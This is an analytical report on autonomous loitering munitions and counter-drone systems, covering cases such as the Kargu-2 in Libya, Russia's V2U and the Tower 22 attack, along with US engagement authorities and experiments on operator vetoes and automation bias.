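Bode and Watts, two political scientists, compiled a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions from ten countries. Eight are Israeli and four American, and the rest include Chinese, Russian and Turkish models. The sample is not random, because they chose it to cover established producers, newer ones and weapons with a combat record. A few of the weapons never entered service. They excluded Iran's Shahed-136, which other analysts class as a one-way attack drone, and weapons used by non-state groups.

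For each munition they recorded what it does by itself in flight and in targeting, and what its operator does. They preferred material from manufacturers and defence ministries, then filled gaps from news reports, other catalogues and social media. The result is a set of descriptions without numerical scores. They found that:

- all 24 munitions appear to have some automated navigation;
- manufacturers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop;
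- manufacturers or other sources attribute an abort feature to a majority;
- at least eight, including both Switchblade models, reportedly have software that recognizes targets or objects;
- 14 can carry fragmentation warheads for use against people.

Bode and Watts also describe how the targets have changed. Early loitering munitions targeted radars, which are plainly military and easy to identify by their signals, while many newer ones are for use against soldiers and light vehicles, often in cities. They conclude that many of these weapons have a latent ability to select and attack targets without a person, and that human control may be becoming "more nominal than meaningful". They want a treaty that would require a person to assess each target in real time, limit how long and how widely such weapons may search, and ban machine learning from their targeting functions.

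The catalogue documents well what manufacturers offer but is weak evidence of what soldiers do. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not see the rules of engagement, and they warn that companies exaggerate autonomy to customers and understate it to critics. Their worry about control also fits some of the weapons better than others. Defenders of these weapons are right to point out that a Switchblade operator who watches the target until impact has more control than a mortar crew firing at map coordinates. The worry is much more convincing for weapons that search a wide area for anything matching a profile, and for weapons that could gain this ability through a software update. An AeroVironment official suggested in 2023 that the Switchblade could be updated in this way, saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

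### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a 7 kg quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, with a range of 10 km and a flight time of 30 minutes. It became famous because of one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo. The panel described a 2020 offensive by the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli against Khalifa Haftar's forces. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and convoys. It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. News outlets around the world reported this as the first autonomous attack on people.

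The panel's wording supports less than that, because its "or" leaves open whether Kargu-2s or remotely piloted drones hit the retreating troops. The panel describes how the munitions were programmed but identifies no attack that one carried out without an operator. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) points out that the panel also does not say for certain that such a weapon killed anyone. The next paragraph of the panel's report mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The panel's firmest finding is that Turkey broke the embargo by supplying the Kargu-2.

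STM denied that the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously. Its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. But in 2018 STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and it dropped this language only after the UN report. Bode and Watts think the technology probably did not change when the marketing did. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy in 2018 and a reputational reason to understate it in 2021, so neither account is enough to establish what happened. The drone's software and mission logs, or its operators' testimony, might be. If the 2018 description was accurate, US policy would treat the Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon even if every attack in Libya was manual.

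The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side. This got far less attention, although it has been publicly known for decades that the Harpy can choose its own target. That is probably because the Harpy attacks radars, while the troubling claim about the Kargu-2 was that it had hunted people.

### How jamming spread terminal guidance in Ukraine

By 2026, drones were carrying out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. An attack by a small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Most of these drones need a continuous link to the pilot and crash or drift away if jamming breaks it.

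Both armies have looked for ways around this, which differ in whether the operator can still abort. Some drones unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them, which jammers cannot affect. The cable keeps the operator in control to the end, but its weight reduces range and payload. Onboard tracking needs no cable and lets the drone complete its attack without a link in the final approach, but the operator can no longer abort during that phase.

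Russia has adopted onboard tracking on a large scale. All mass-produced Molniya loitering munitions now come with basic machine vision. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 of Russia's more sophisticated Lancet. The Molniya initially cost about $300, while the Lancet costs around $50,000. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids have become routine in Ukraine, too.

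It is hard to tell from outside whether a person or software controls a Lancet in the last phase of its attack. A reconnaissance drone usually finds the target, people at a ground station select it, and the station sends its coordinates and image to the munition. One Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the last phase. The manufacturer has also publicized strikes on fast naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of one strike told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path looked like that of a manually controlled drone.

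ARI observes that autonomy is most useful when communications are lost, but that is also when nobody can recall a weapon that is making a mistake. Terminal tracking limits the danger, because a person has already chosen the target and only seconds remain before impact. It is greater if the weapon also has to find the target after losing contact.

### What examinations of the V2U established

Russia's V2U drone may be such a weapon. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the drone's components in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front. The agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets with AI (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The agency belongs to a party to the war, but outsiders can check the photographs it published of the parts.

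The V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer that can recognize objects in live video. It navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* also describes a two-way connection through the mobile phone network. According to UNITED24 Media, this connection used a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, and an operator could use it to take over and fly the drone by hand. People could therefore still intervene in the early version, at least where it had reception.

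CSIS reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. This is the strongest evidence about the V2U because it doesn't depend on interpreting the drone's behaviour. Because the later drones have no receiver, operators can't redirect them or call them off after launch.

How the drone chooses targets is less certain. CSIS says it reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available image-recognition network, to detect vehicles, infrastructure and people. The same hardware could let the drone search an area for anything that looks like a vehicle, which would make it autonomous under US policy. Or the crew could load a picture of one building and use the camera only to find that building, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence and CSIS both believe it searches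 for targets itself. How often it picks the wrong target is unknown, and trained recognition networks can fail in ways that are hard to foresee.

Claims about group behaviour are even less well supported. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia sends the drones out in groups of two to about six. CSIS suggests the drones recognize each other by wing markings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together.

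CSIS treats the incident as evidence that the drones chose their targets as a group. However, it happened before the modems disappeared, so an operator might have redirected the drones over the phone network. It is also unclear how observers knew the original mission.

CSIS publications differ on how to describe the V2U. One concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. *Defining Autonomy* holds that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though the V2U comes closest. End-to-end autonomy here means that the drone receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the one in Directive 3000.09 is looser and the V2U could meet it without meeting the stricter one.

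Removing the modem left Ukrainian forces with no control signal to jam, but it also means Russian commanders cannot recall the electric version during its flight of up to an hour, even if their own troops enter the search area.

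## How counter-drone systems divide the decision to fire

A base may defend itself against loitering munitions and other drones with jammers, guns, interceptors and lasers, which soldiers call effectors. Control of these is more spread out than in a Patriot battery's van. A guard may hold the jammer, a specialist crew may run the laser, and an officer in an operations center may have to approve the use of both. How much of a mistake a crew can undo also depends on the effector, since a crew can switch off a jammer during an engagement but cannot recall a burst of shells.

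### Why drones strain the usual permissions

Crewed aircraft usually follow known routes, carry transponders and have someone aboard who can answer a radio warning. Small drones mostly lack all of this. They can look like birds on radar, and few carry military IFF, so a missing IFF reply is almost no evidence that a drone is hostile. In the United States, most civilian drones must broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal with the drone's identity and position. This helps security staff find a careless hobbyist, but an attacker can leave it off.

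Armies also fly many drones of their own, often from the base they are defending. Because a drone has nobody aboard, a commander can reasonably accept weaker identification before firing at one than before firing at a crewed aircraft. That reasoning fails if the target is actually a crewed helicopter, and it doesn't account for the danger to people below.

The price and number of drones make the decision to fire harder. Attack drones such as Russia's Molniya cost far less than an interceptor missile, and Ukraine says Russian bombardment has drained its missile stocks, as Cook (2026) reports in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*. An officer therefore has to decide which weapon to use on a drone as well as whether to fire. A headquarters that can approve each shot at a bomber can hardly do the same for 40 drones that arrive together. Commanders have good reason to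 let people at the site decide, as in the Joint Chiefs' example, where short-range units make their own decisions about unmanned aircraft.

### One drone, from detection to fire

Suppose a drone flies toward a base at 50 metres per second and the base's radar detects it 10 km away. The defenders have 200 seconds. A typical engagement goes like this:

1. The radar reports the drone's position. A radio receiver may pick up its control signal, and an operator points a camera at it.
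2. Command software merges these reports into one track and shows it to the operations center alongside known friendly flights.
3. The watch team identifies the track. It checks the flight schedule, studies the video and may call neighbouring units to ask whether the drone is theirs.
4. The team, often with a recommendation from the software, picks an effector that can reach the drone without endangering whatever is behind it.
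5. Whoever holds engagement authority for that effector gives permission, or applies a standing permission.
6. The crew fires, and the team checks whether the drone is still coming.

If the first effector fails, the team goes back to the fourth step with less time. Suppose the base has a jammer that reaches 4 km and a gun that reaches 1.5 km. The drone comes within the jammer's range after 120 seconds. After 30 seconds of unsuccessful jamming, the drone is 2.5 km away, and the team has 20 seconds to get permission for the gun before the drone comes within the gun's range. A commander who wants the gun to fire in time will probably have to arrange permission in advance.

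Layering helps operators abort, because the crew can start with the effector whose effects are easiest to undo. But if all the effectors use the same track, one wrong label in the command software misleads every crew at once, much as false tracks spread between Patriot stations in 2003.

The division of labour among units is still unsettled. According to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2023), air-defence specialists generally operate the larger systems that protect an area, such as high-energy lasers and long-range interceptors, while ordinary combat units protect themselves with guns, nets and handheld devices. The report treats the exact split, and the authority each group should have, as the central question.

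Shared software also has to connect equipment from many suppliers. In June 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General changed the subject of an evaluation to whether the Department's counter-drone systems can work together (*Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2026).

### What a crew can stop and what it can undo

Stopping a weapon is different from undoing its effect, and the effectors differ on both counts:

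| Effector | Who typically permits its use | How fast the effect arrives | What happens after an order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | The local crew or a guard, under standing permission | Interference is immediate; the drone's reaction varies | Interference ends at once, and a drone still in the air may recover |
| Gun | The local crew or operations center, or a rule in automatic mode | Within a few seconds | Firing ends, but shells in the air continue |
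| Interceptor missile or drone | An air-defence unit | Seconds to minutes | Depends on the data link; some interceptor drones can turn back |
| Laser | A specialist crew | Light arrives at once; damage takes longer | The beam ends at once, but any damage remains |

Mistakes are easiest to correct with jamming. If the watch team learns that it is jamming a friendly drone, the team can stop, and the drone's pilot may regain control. This supports the exemption from senior review that Directive 3000.09 gives to non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. But the effect is not always reversible, because a drone that loses its link may land, drift away or crash, depending on its design. Jamming can also disrupt other radio users nearby.

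Jamming is also the effector that attackers have worked hardest to defeat. Drones without a control link, such as the later V2Us, have no control signal to jam. As attackers remove these links, defenders have to rely more on guns, interceptors and lasers, whose effects they cannot undo.

Guns have the shortest abort window after firing. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists the Navy's Phalanx gun as firing 4,500 rounds per minute, or 75 per second, at a muzzle velocity of 1.1 km per second. A shell needs at least 1.4 seconds to travel 1.5 km, so when an operator stops firing at a target that far away, about 100 shells are already in the air. According to the same study, the gun deliberately spreads its shells to compensate for aiming errors, so many are bound to miss. Shells that self-destruct after a set time reduce the danger on the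 ground, but nobody can trigger them early to spare the target.

Interceptors vary much more in whether an operator can call them off after launch. Operators cannot recall a missile that has no data link, while an interceptor drone with a link gives its operator the same options as a loitering munition. Anduril, an American arms company, designed its Roadrunner interceptor to fly back and land if the operator decides not to attack. A commander can launch such an interceptor at a doubtful track and decide later whether to attack, which nobody can safely do with a gun.

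An operator can abort a laser engagement during the shot, because the beam must heat one spot on the drone until something fails. If that takes four seconds and the operator recognizes a friendly drone after one, switching off the beam may still save it. But the short range of current lasers leaves little time to decide before firing. Cook reports that Ukraine's Blysk laser, which shot down a jet-powered Russian drone in November 2026, can reach targets up to 1 km away. A drone flying at 100 metres per second covers that distance in ten seconds.

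### Phalanx at sea and on land

The same Phalanx gun can work by consent or by exception. The US Navy developed Phalanx in the 1970s as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. It combines a radar, a computer and a 20 mm gun on one mount. In a brochure, General Dynamics OTS (2024) calls it the only deployed weapon of its kind that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill "completely" autonomously.

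The gun has two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer decides which track is a threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. Sailors supervise from a panel on or below deck, an arrangement called management by exception. In manual mode, the computer evaluates the threat and recommends firing, but an operator must fire the gun, which is called management by consent. The operator still depends on the computer's evaluation, although a later version added an infrared camera that lets a person see the target.

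The US military adapted Phalanx to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells, and later also used it against drones. A Raytheon briefing on the land-based version offers customers three arrangements: a man in the loop, autonomous operation, or integration with other systems. US crews on land appear to have used the first, with an operator confirming that the target is not a friendly aircraft before the gun fires. This step makes more sense on land than at sea, because helicopters constantly fly in and out of a large base and people live under the shells' path. But Raytheon's list suggests that the gun can fire without this confirmation, so whether an operator must approve an engagement depends on the setting a commander chooses.

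A mistaken engagement in the 1991 Gulf War illustrates the risk of the automatic mode. On February 25, Iraq fired anti-ship missiles toward the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips meant to confuse the missiles' radar. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, which no sailor had judged to be a threat. Several rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died. Once the gun had fired, nobody could stop or redirect the rounds.

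### Mistaken shots at friendly drones

Crews make this kind of mistake with small drones even when a person decides whether to fire, and it happens with large drones too. In February 2024, a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9, a drone with the wingspan of a small airliner. Both missiles missed, according to *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024).

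On February 26, 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, on the Mexican border. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), as Funk and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press. DroneXL (2026) attributes the shootdown to a coordination failure, as CBP had not told the military it was flying there. About two weeks earlier, the same laser system had shot down four party balloons near El Paso. The resulting airspace closure shut the city's airport for eight hours and diverted medical flights.

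The Pentagon described the Fort Hancock shot as a use of its counter-drone authorities against a drone in military airspace (quoted in Quesada, 2026, *Pentagon Used Laser to Mistakenly Take Down CBP Drone*). It has not said publicly how the crew judged the threat or who approved the shot. A faster abort would probably not have helped, because the people who knew the target was friendly did not control the weapon, as on USS Gettysburg, and a laser can down a drone before another agency has time to call.

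Duckworth, a US senator, asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both Texas incidents together. The inspectors general appear to have published no findings by early December, so the account of the cause still comes from press reports and officials' statements.

The government has been more open about the danger to airliners. In April 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Pentagon completed a safety assessment of the laser and agreed that it poses no undue risk to passenger aircraft (FAA, 2026). That eases concern about stray light, but it doesn't settle whether a crew can tell a smuggler's drone from a border agent's.

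The military has kept using the weapon. By September, it had shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks, and drone activity at the U.S.-Mexico border had fallen by 75 percent, according to military officials in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*. In November, federal agencies signed an agreement on countering drones without endangering civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

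### Tower 22: the cost of not acting

Caution can also lead to deaths. On January 28, 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people while most of the base's 350 troops slept. Stars and Stripes (2025) carried The Washington Post's account of the Army investigation, which the Post obtained in heavily redacted form.

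About 90 minutes before the attack, the base received an intelligence report that militias were discussing a drone strike on social media. At 5:30 a.m., the watch team was tracking a returning American surveillance drone. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on the radar screen, approaching from the south. The team kept its attention and its main camera on the American drone. Nobody assessed the object as a threat, and about four minutes later it exploded among the living quarters.

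Investigators found that the team had failed to examine the attacking drone at all. Team members told them they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or judged too far away to matter. The radar did not classify what it detected, so a tired crew on a 12-hour shift had to do it. Early reports, including *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), had said that the defenders may have mistaken the attacker for a returning American drone.

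Tower 22 had no gun or missile to fire, so it is somewhat misleading to describe the case as one of withholding fire. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the headquarters above the base, had turned down a request for a system that could shoot down drones. The base had only electronic warfare equipment, which might have failed even if the crew had used it in time. Investigators thought the militia might have programmed the drone's arrival to coincide with the landing, and a drone on a programmed route may not need an operator's signal.

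An order to take cover would have been more useful and required no engagement authority. With a false alarm, the troops would have lost some sleep. But an enlisted leader was running the shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The Army later shortened the night shift to eight hours and assigned more leaders to the base.

The amount of identification required should depend on the action. A crew can sound the alarm on slight suspicion, jam on somewhat stronger evidence, and fire the gun only at a track that someone has examined. Requiring certainty before every action would have made Tower 22 no safer, and letting the crew fire at every unknown object would have endangered the American drone that was landing.

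On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army shared initial findings with the families, but the military had not released the investigation by August 5, when US Senator Baldwin (2026) wrote to the commander of US forces in the region about it. It is not yet clear whether a decision about firing played any part in the deaths.

### Who may fire at home and overseas

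American forces overseas fire at drones under their rules of engagement and the right of self-defence, within any limits the host country sets. A drone that appears to be attacking can meet the criteria for being declared hostile, and the local unit may then be free to shoot.

In the United States, shooting down a drone or jamming its signals ordinarily risks breaking federal laws on aircraft sabotage, computer access and wiretapping. Congress has made an exception in section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It lets the secretary of defense authorize personnel to track a drone, warn its operator, disrupt or take over its controls, seize it, or destroy it with reasonable force.

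The exception has limits that an overseas commander does not face. It covers only facilities and assets in the United States and its territories that the Department has designated and that serve listed missions, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defence. The Department must coordinate with the FAA if its guidance might affect aviation. The guidance must also require personnel, when practicable and safe, to consider identifying or warning the operator before they jam, seize or destroy the drone. The authority expires at the end of 2030.

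Section 130i applies to jammers as well as guns. Directive 3000.09 may let the Department develop an automatic jammer without senior review, but a base in Texas still needs authority under section 130i to use it on someone's drone.

On December 8, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave commanders more latitude within this law. The new policy no longer limits them to the area inside the base's fence, treats unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility as a threat, and lets commanders judge threats by the "totality of circumstances" (the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*). The Department left out detailed engagement criteria to give commanders flexibility, according to its fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

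A commander weighing all the circumstances can account for things no rule-writer foresaw, but nobody can check that judgment in advance, whereas a crew can read and test the conditions in an Aegis doctrine statement before a deployment. The judgment also depends on what the commander knows. The policy allows the military to share drone tracks with the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department. Sharing them might have prevented the Fort Hancock shootdown. Commanders had until about February 6 to write local procedures. The shootdown happened 20 days later, but nothing published so far links the two.

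The services have not always interpreted section 130i the same way. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the director of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work, to report on how each service interprets it.

### What the autumn 2026 memo changed

Hegseth's next major order on the subject, "Accelerating Employment of Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems to Protect American Airspace Sovereignty", dated September 28, 2026, concerns the approvals a base needs before it can put a system into service, rather than who may fire. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a summary of the Department's announcement, states that the memo leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged, including those under section 130i.

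The memo deals with four kinds of approval:

- **Authority to operate.** Despite its name, this is a security approval to run a system on military networks. The Department is to create a single process that takes days or weeks instead of months.
- **Radio spectrum.** The chief information officer must recommend ways to approve frequencies faster.
- **Weapons safety.** The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
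- **Legal review.** Lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

Officials must also treat delay as an operational risk and give the task force a written explanation of any refusal. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) writes that the memo appears to give the task force a way to enforce its priorities.

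Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated November 5. The changes that Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* do not affect who may fire. The corrected copy removes references to a deputy general counsel, drops a sentence about that deputy's help in coordinating fielding reviews, and requires the services to send completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

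The memo could still affect engagements indirectly, because a crew can only choose among the effectors it has. A base that gets a jammer sooner may not have to use a gun first. The rule on repeated safety reviews carries some risk, depending largely on whether officials treat a software update that changes how a system identifies drones as a "material change". Faster approvals also don't increase the supply of equipment. Army Central refused Tower 22 an air-defence system because only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment.

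## Whether operators can use a veto in the time they have

Aegis ships, Patriot batteries, loitering munitions and counter-drone systems all give someone a veto, but they differ in what happens if that person does nothing and in how late the person can still act:

| System | What a person authorizes | If nobody acts | Last moment to stop | Need for a link to the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | One track, or in Auto-Special any track that matches a doctrine statement | No launch, except in Auto-Special with the weapons live | Seconds before impact | To destroy a missile in flight |
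| Patriot | One track, or in automatic mode any track that the computer selects | No launch in semi-automatic mode; launch in automatic mode if the launchers are ready | Seconds before impact | To abort a missile in flight |
| Loitering munition | One target seen on video; for the Harpy, a type of radar within an area | It keeps circling; a Harpy attacks any match | Late in the dive; for the original Harpy, launch | To pick a target and to abort; none for the Harpy |
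| Counter-drone system | One track, or in an automatic mode any track that the computer judges a threat | No fire in manual mode; fire in automatic mode | Jammer or laser: during use. Gun: before the shells leave the barrel. Interceptor: varies | Only to recall an interceptor |

An operator can withhold consent by doing nothing. Vetoing an engagement under management by exception is harder, because the operator has to notice the error, decide and act before a deadline. Aborting after launch requires the same steps under both management by consent and management by exception.

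### Time to decide before launch

Suppose a radar detects a missile at distance *D*, and the defenders must intercept it before it comes closer than distance *d*. At speed *v*, the missile covers the ground in between in (*D* − *d*)/*v* seconds. The interceptor, at speed *u*, needs *d*/*u* seconds to fly out to the meeting point, and classifying the track takes *k* seconds. The rest is available for a decision:

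decision time = (*D* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*u* − *k*

Take an invented case in which the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the radar detects it at 27 km, and the defenders must intercept it by 3 km. The interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and classification takes 15 seconds:

24,000/300 − 3,000/900 − 15 = 80 − 3.3 − 15 ≈ 62 seconds

In a minute, a trained officer can check the track's altitude, speed and IFF history, and perhaps call a neighbouring unit. But if twelve missiles arrive together and one officer reviews them in turn, each gets about 5 seconds of that minute, even if the computer classifies all twelve within the same 15 seconds. The officer has time to press a button but hardly enough to check whether the computer classified the missile correctly. A second officer at another console would double the time per missile if the two can work independently.

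The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Decision time for one missile |
|---|---|
| None | 62 seconds |
| The missile flies at 600 metres per second | 22 seconds |
| The radar detects a low-flying missile only at 15 km | 22 seconds |
| Classification takes 30 seconds | 47 seconds |
| The crew wants to intercept at 9 km, to leave time for a second shot | 35 seconds |

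Doubling the missile's speed cuts the officer's decision time by almost two-thirds, rather than by half, because classification and the interceptor's flight still take just as long. Faster classification gives the officer more time, but only if it is no less accurate.

### How late an abort can work

To abort an attack after launch, an operator must see that something is wrong, decide to abort and press the button. The command must then reach the weapon, and the weapon must respond. The weapon keeps flying during this time, so the shortest distance from the target at which an abort can still succeed is the weapon's speed multiplied by the total delay. For a loitering munition diving at 80 metres per second with a total delay of 2.5 seconds, that distance is 200 metres.

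Whether an abort works therefore depends as much on the camera as on the abort button. An operator who can tell at 250 metres that the people beside a truck are civilians should be able to abort in time, but if the picture is too coarse to show this until 150 metres, the abort comes too late. With a half-second video delay, the munition is 40 metres closer than it looks, so the last abort distance grows to 240 metres. An operator who is busy with a second munition and takes 10 seconds to react would need 800 metres.

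The same 2.5-second delay leaves almost no time to abort in the missile example. An interceptor that meets its target at 3 km flies for only 3.3 seconds, so the mistake would have to become visible within 0.8 seconds of launch. For an interception at 9 km, that limit would be 7.5 seconds. In close-range air defence, the veto is nearly useless unless the operator uses it before launch.

### How many mistakes get through

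Let *e* be the system's error rate, the share of the engagements it proposes that are against the wrong target. Let *c* be the chance that the operator catches such an error in time. The rate of mistaken engagements is then:

*e*(1 − *c*)

If the system proposes 1,000 engagements and *e* is 2 percent, 20 of them are mistakes. An operator who catches nine errors in ten lets two through, and one who catches half lets ten through. If *c* is zero, all 20 go ahead, just as they would with nobody at the console. Hawley meant this when he called an automated system with a poorly trained crew fully automated in practice.

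*c* can vary for the same operator. An officer might catch most errors with 62 seconds per track and very few with 5. *c* may also fall as the system improves. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If better software cuts *e* from 4 percent to 1 percent, but operators relax and *c* drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the rate of mistaken engagements stays at 0.8 percent.

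The formula does not count correct engagements that the operator vetoes. If the operator in the example also stops 5 percent of the 980 correct ones, 49 real attackers get past that weapon. A commander who judged operators only by *e*(1 − *c*) would favour one who vetoes everything.

### Why operators miss errors

Automation bias can lead a person to act on the computer's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the computer gave no alert (an error of omission). A failed veto under management by exception is closer to an error of omission, since the mistake happens if the operator does nothing.

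Poor vigilance has a similar effect, even on operators who do not particularly trust the computer. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes it as well established that people are very poor at monitoring systems. An operator may watch correct classifications for hours before a wrong one appears. An earlier report, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), describes how operators lose track of the wider situation when the computer does the moment-to-moment work, and how their skills decay. An officer who no longer classifies tracks by hand gradually becomes less able to check the computer's classifications.

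Even an alert and sceptical operator needs information that contradicts an error in order to catch it. The watch aboard USS Gettysburg had little chance of correcting for missing IFF replies while relying on the display that failed to show them. The same problem can occur without a computer. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where Ramos was a Ranger platoon leader. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in one place. Ramos authorized fire, and the platoon hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Agreement among sources is reassuring only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

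Ramos thinks that software that could flag contradictions might have helped that day, but argues against letting machines make lethal decisions in ground combat. Ramos is less worried about autonomous weapons in structured airspace, and calls telling targets apart there straightforward. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which is a reason to doubt that.

Finally, a heavy workload leaves operators less time and attention for each decision. This worsens the other problems, because a busy operator has less opportunity to look for independent evidence and more reason to accept the computer's answer.

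### Experiments on consent and vetoes

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped run two experiments with tasks that resemble a weapon operator's job. In the first, described in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students paper problems in which they redirected Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to newly discovered targets. After about an hour and a half of training, each student solved one problem with the computer's ranking of the candidate missiles and one without. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because it did not account for a piece of intelligence they had received.

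The students decided significantly faster with the ranking. It had no significant effect on accuracy overall (p = 0.222), but students who had it did significantly worse when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference about twice in 100 tries). Cummings and Guerlain caution that this does not prove that the ranking caused the errors. Students working with pencils are also very different from a ship's crew. Still, the result led Cummings and Guerlain to have the computer in the next prototype list every missile that could reach the target but recommend none.

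They also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a computer's advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that such an aid display the situation rather than tell the pilot what to do, unless it is perfectly reliable.

The second experiment tested a veto directly. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, recruited 12 people with military, piloting or drone experience and gave them 90 to 120 minutes of training. Each then supervised four simulated armed drones in two half-hour sessions. There were four versions of the software:

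- a text table of the schedule;
- the same information as a coloured timeline;
- a timeline that also predicted busy periods and suggested changes;
- a timeline with management by exception, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected.

In the last version, a warning box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report that this version performed best on several measures but also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. These operators had up to six times as long to object as the officer with twelve missiles in the example above, although they also had to manage routes and schedules.

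The version with suggestions performed worst, although its designers meant it to relieve the operator. Operators tried to perfect the whole schedule and became overwhelmed. Most of the delay in the experiment came from operators not realizing that a drone needed attention, which suggests that one person can supervise only a limited number of drones, however good the software.

The sample is very small. Twelve people flew two sessions each, or about six sessions per version, so one inattentive participant could have changed the count of friendly targets considerably. The experiment shows that people can fail to use a 30-second veto, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often they do.

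Two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception for operators of up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report that consent gave the best performance and situational awareness in the first study, but that the second found no difference. They object that both studies applied a single level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission as a whole. This makes it hard to tell whether consent helped with decisions about targets or with something else.

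### Experiments on wrong advice

Much larger studies have used a simpler task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who explained the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

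People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity with AI makes people overconfident in it, while greater familiarity makes them discerning.

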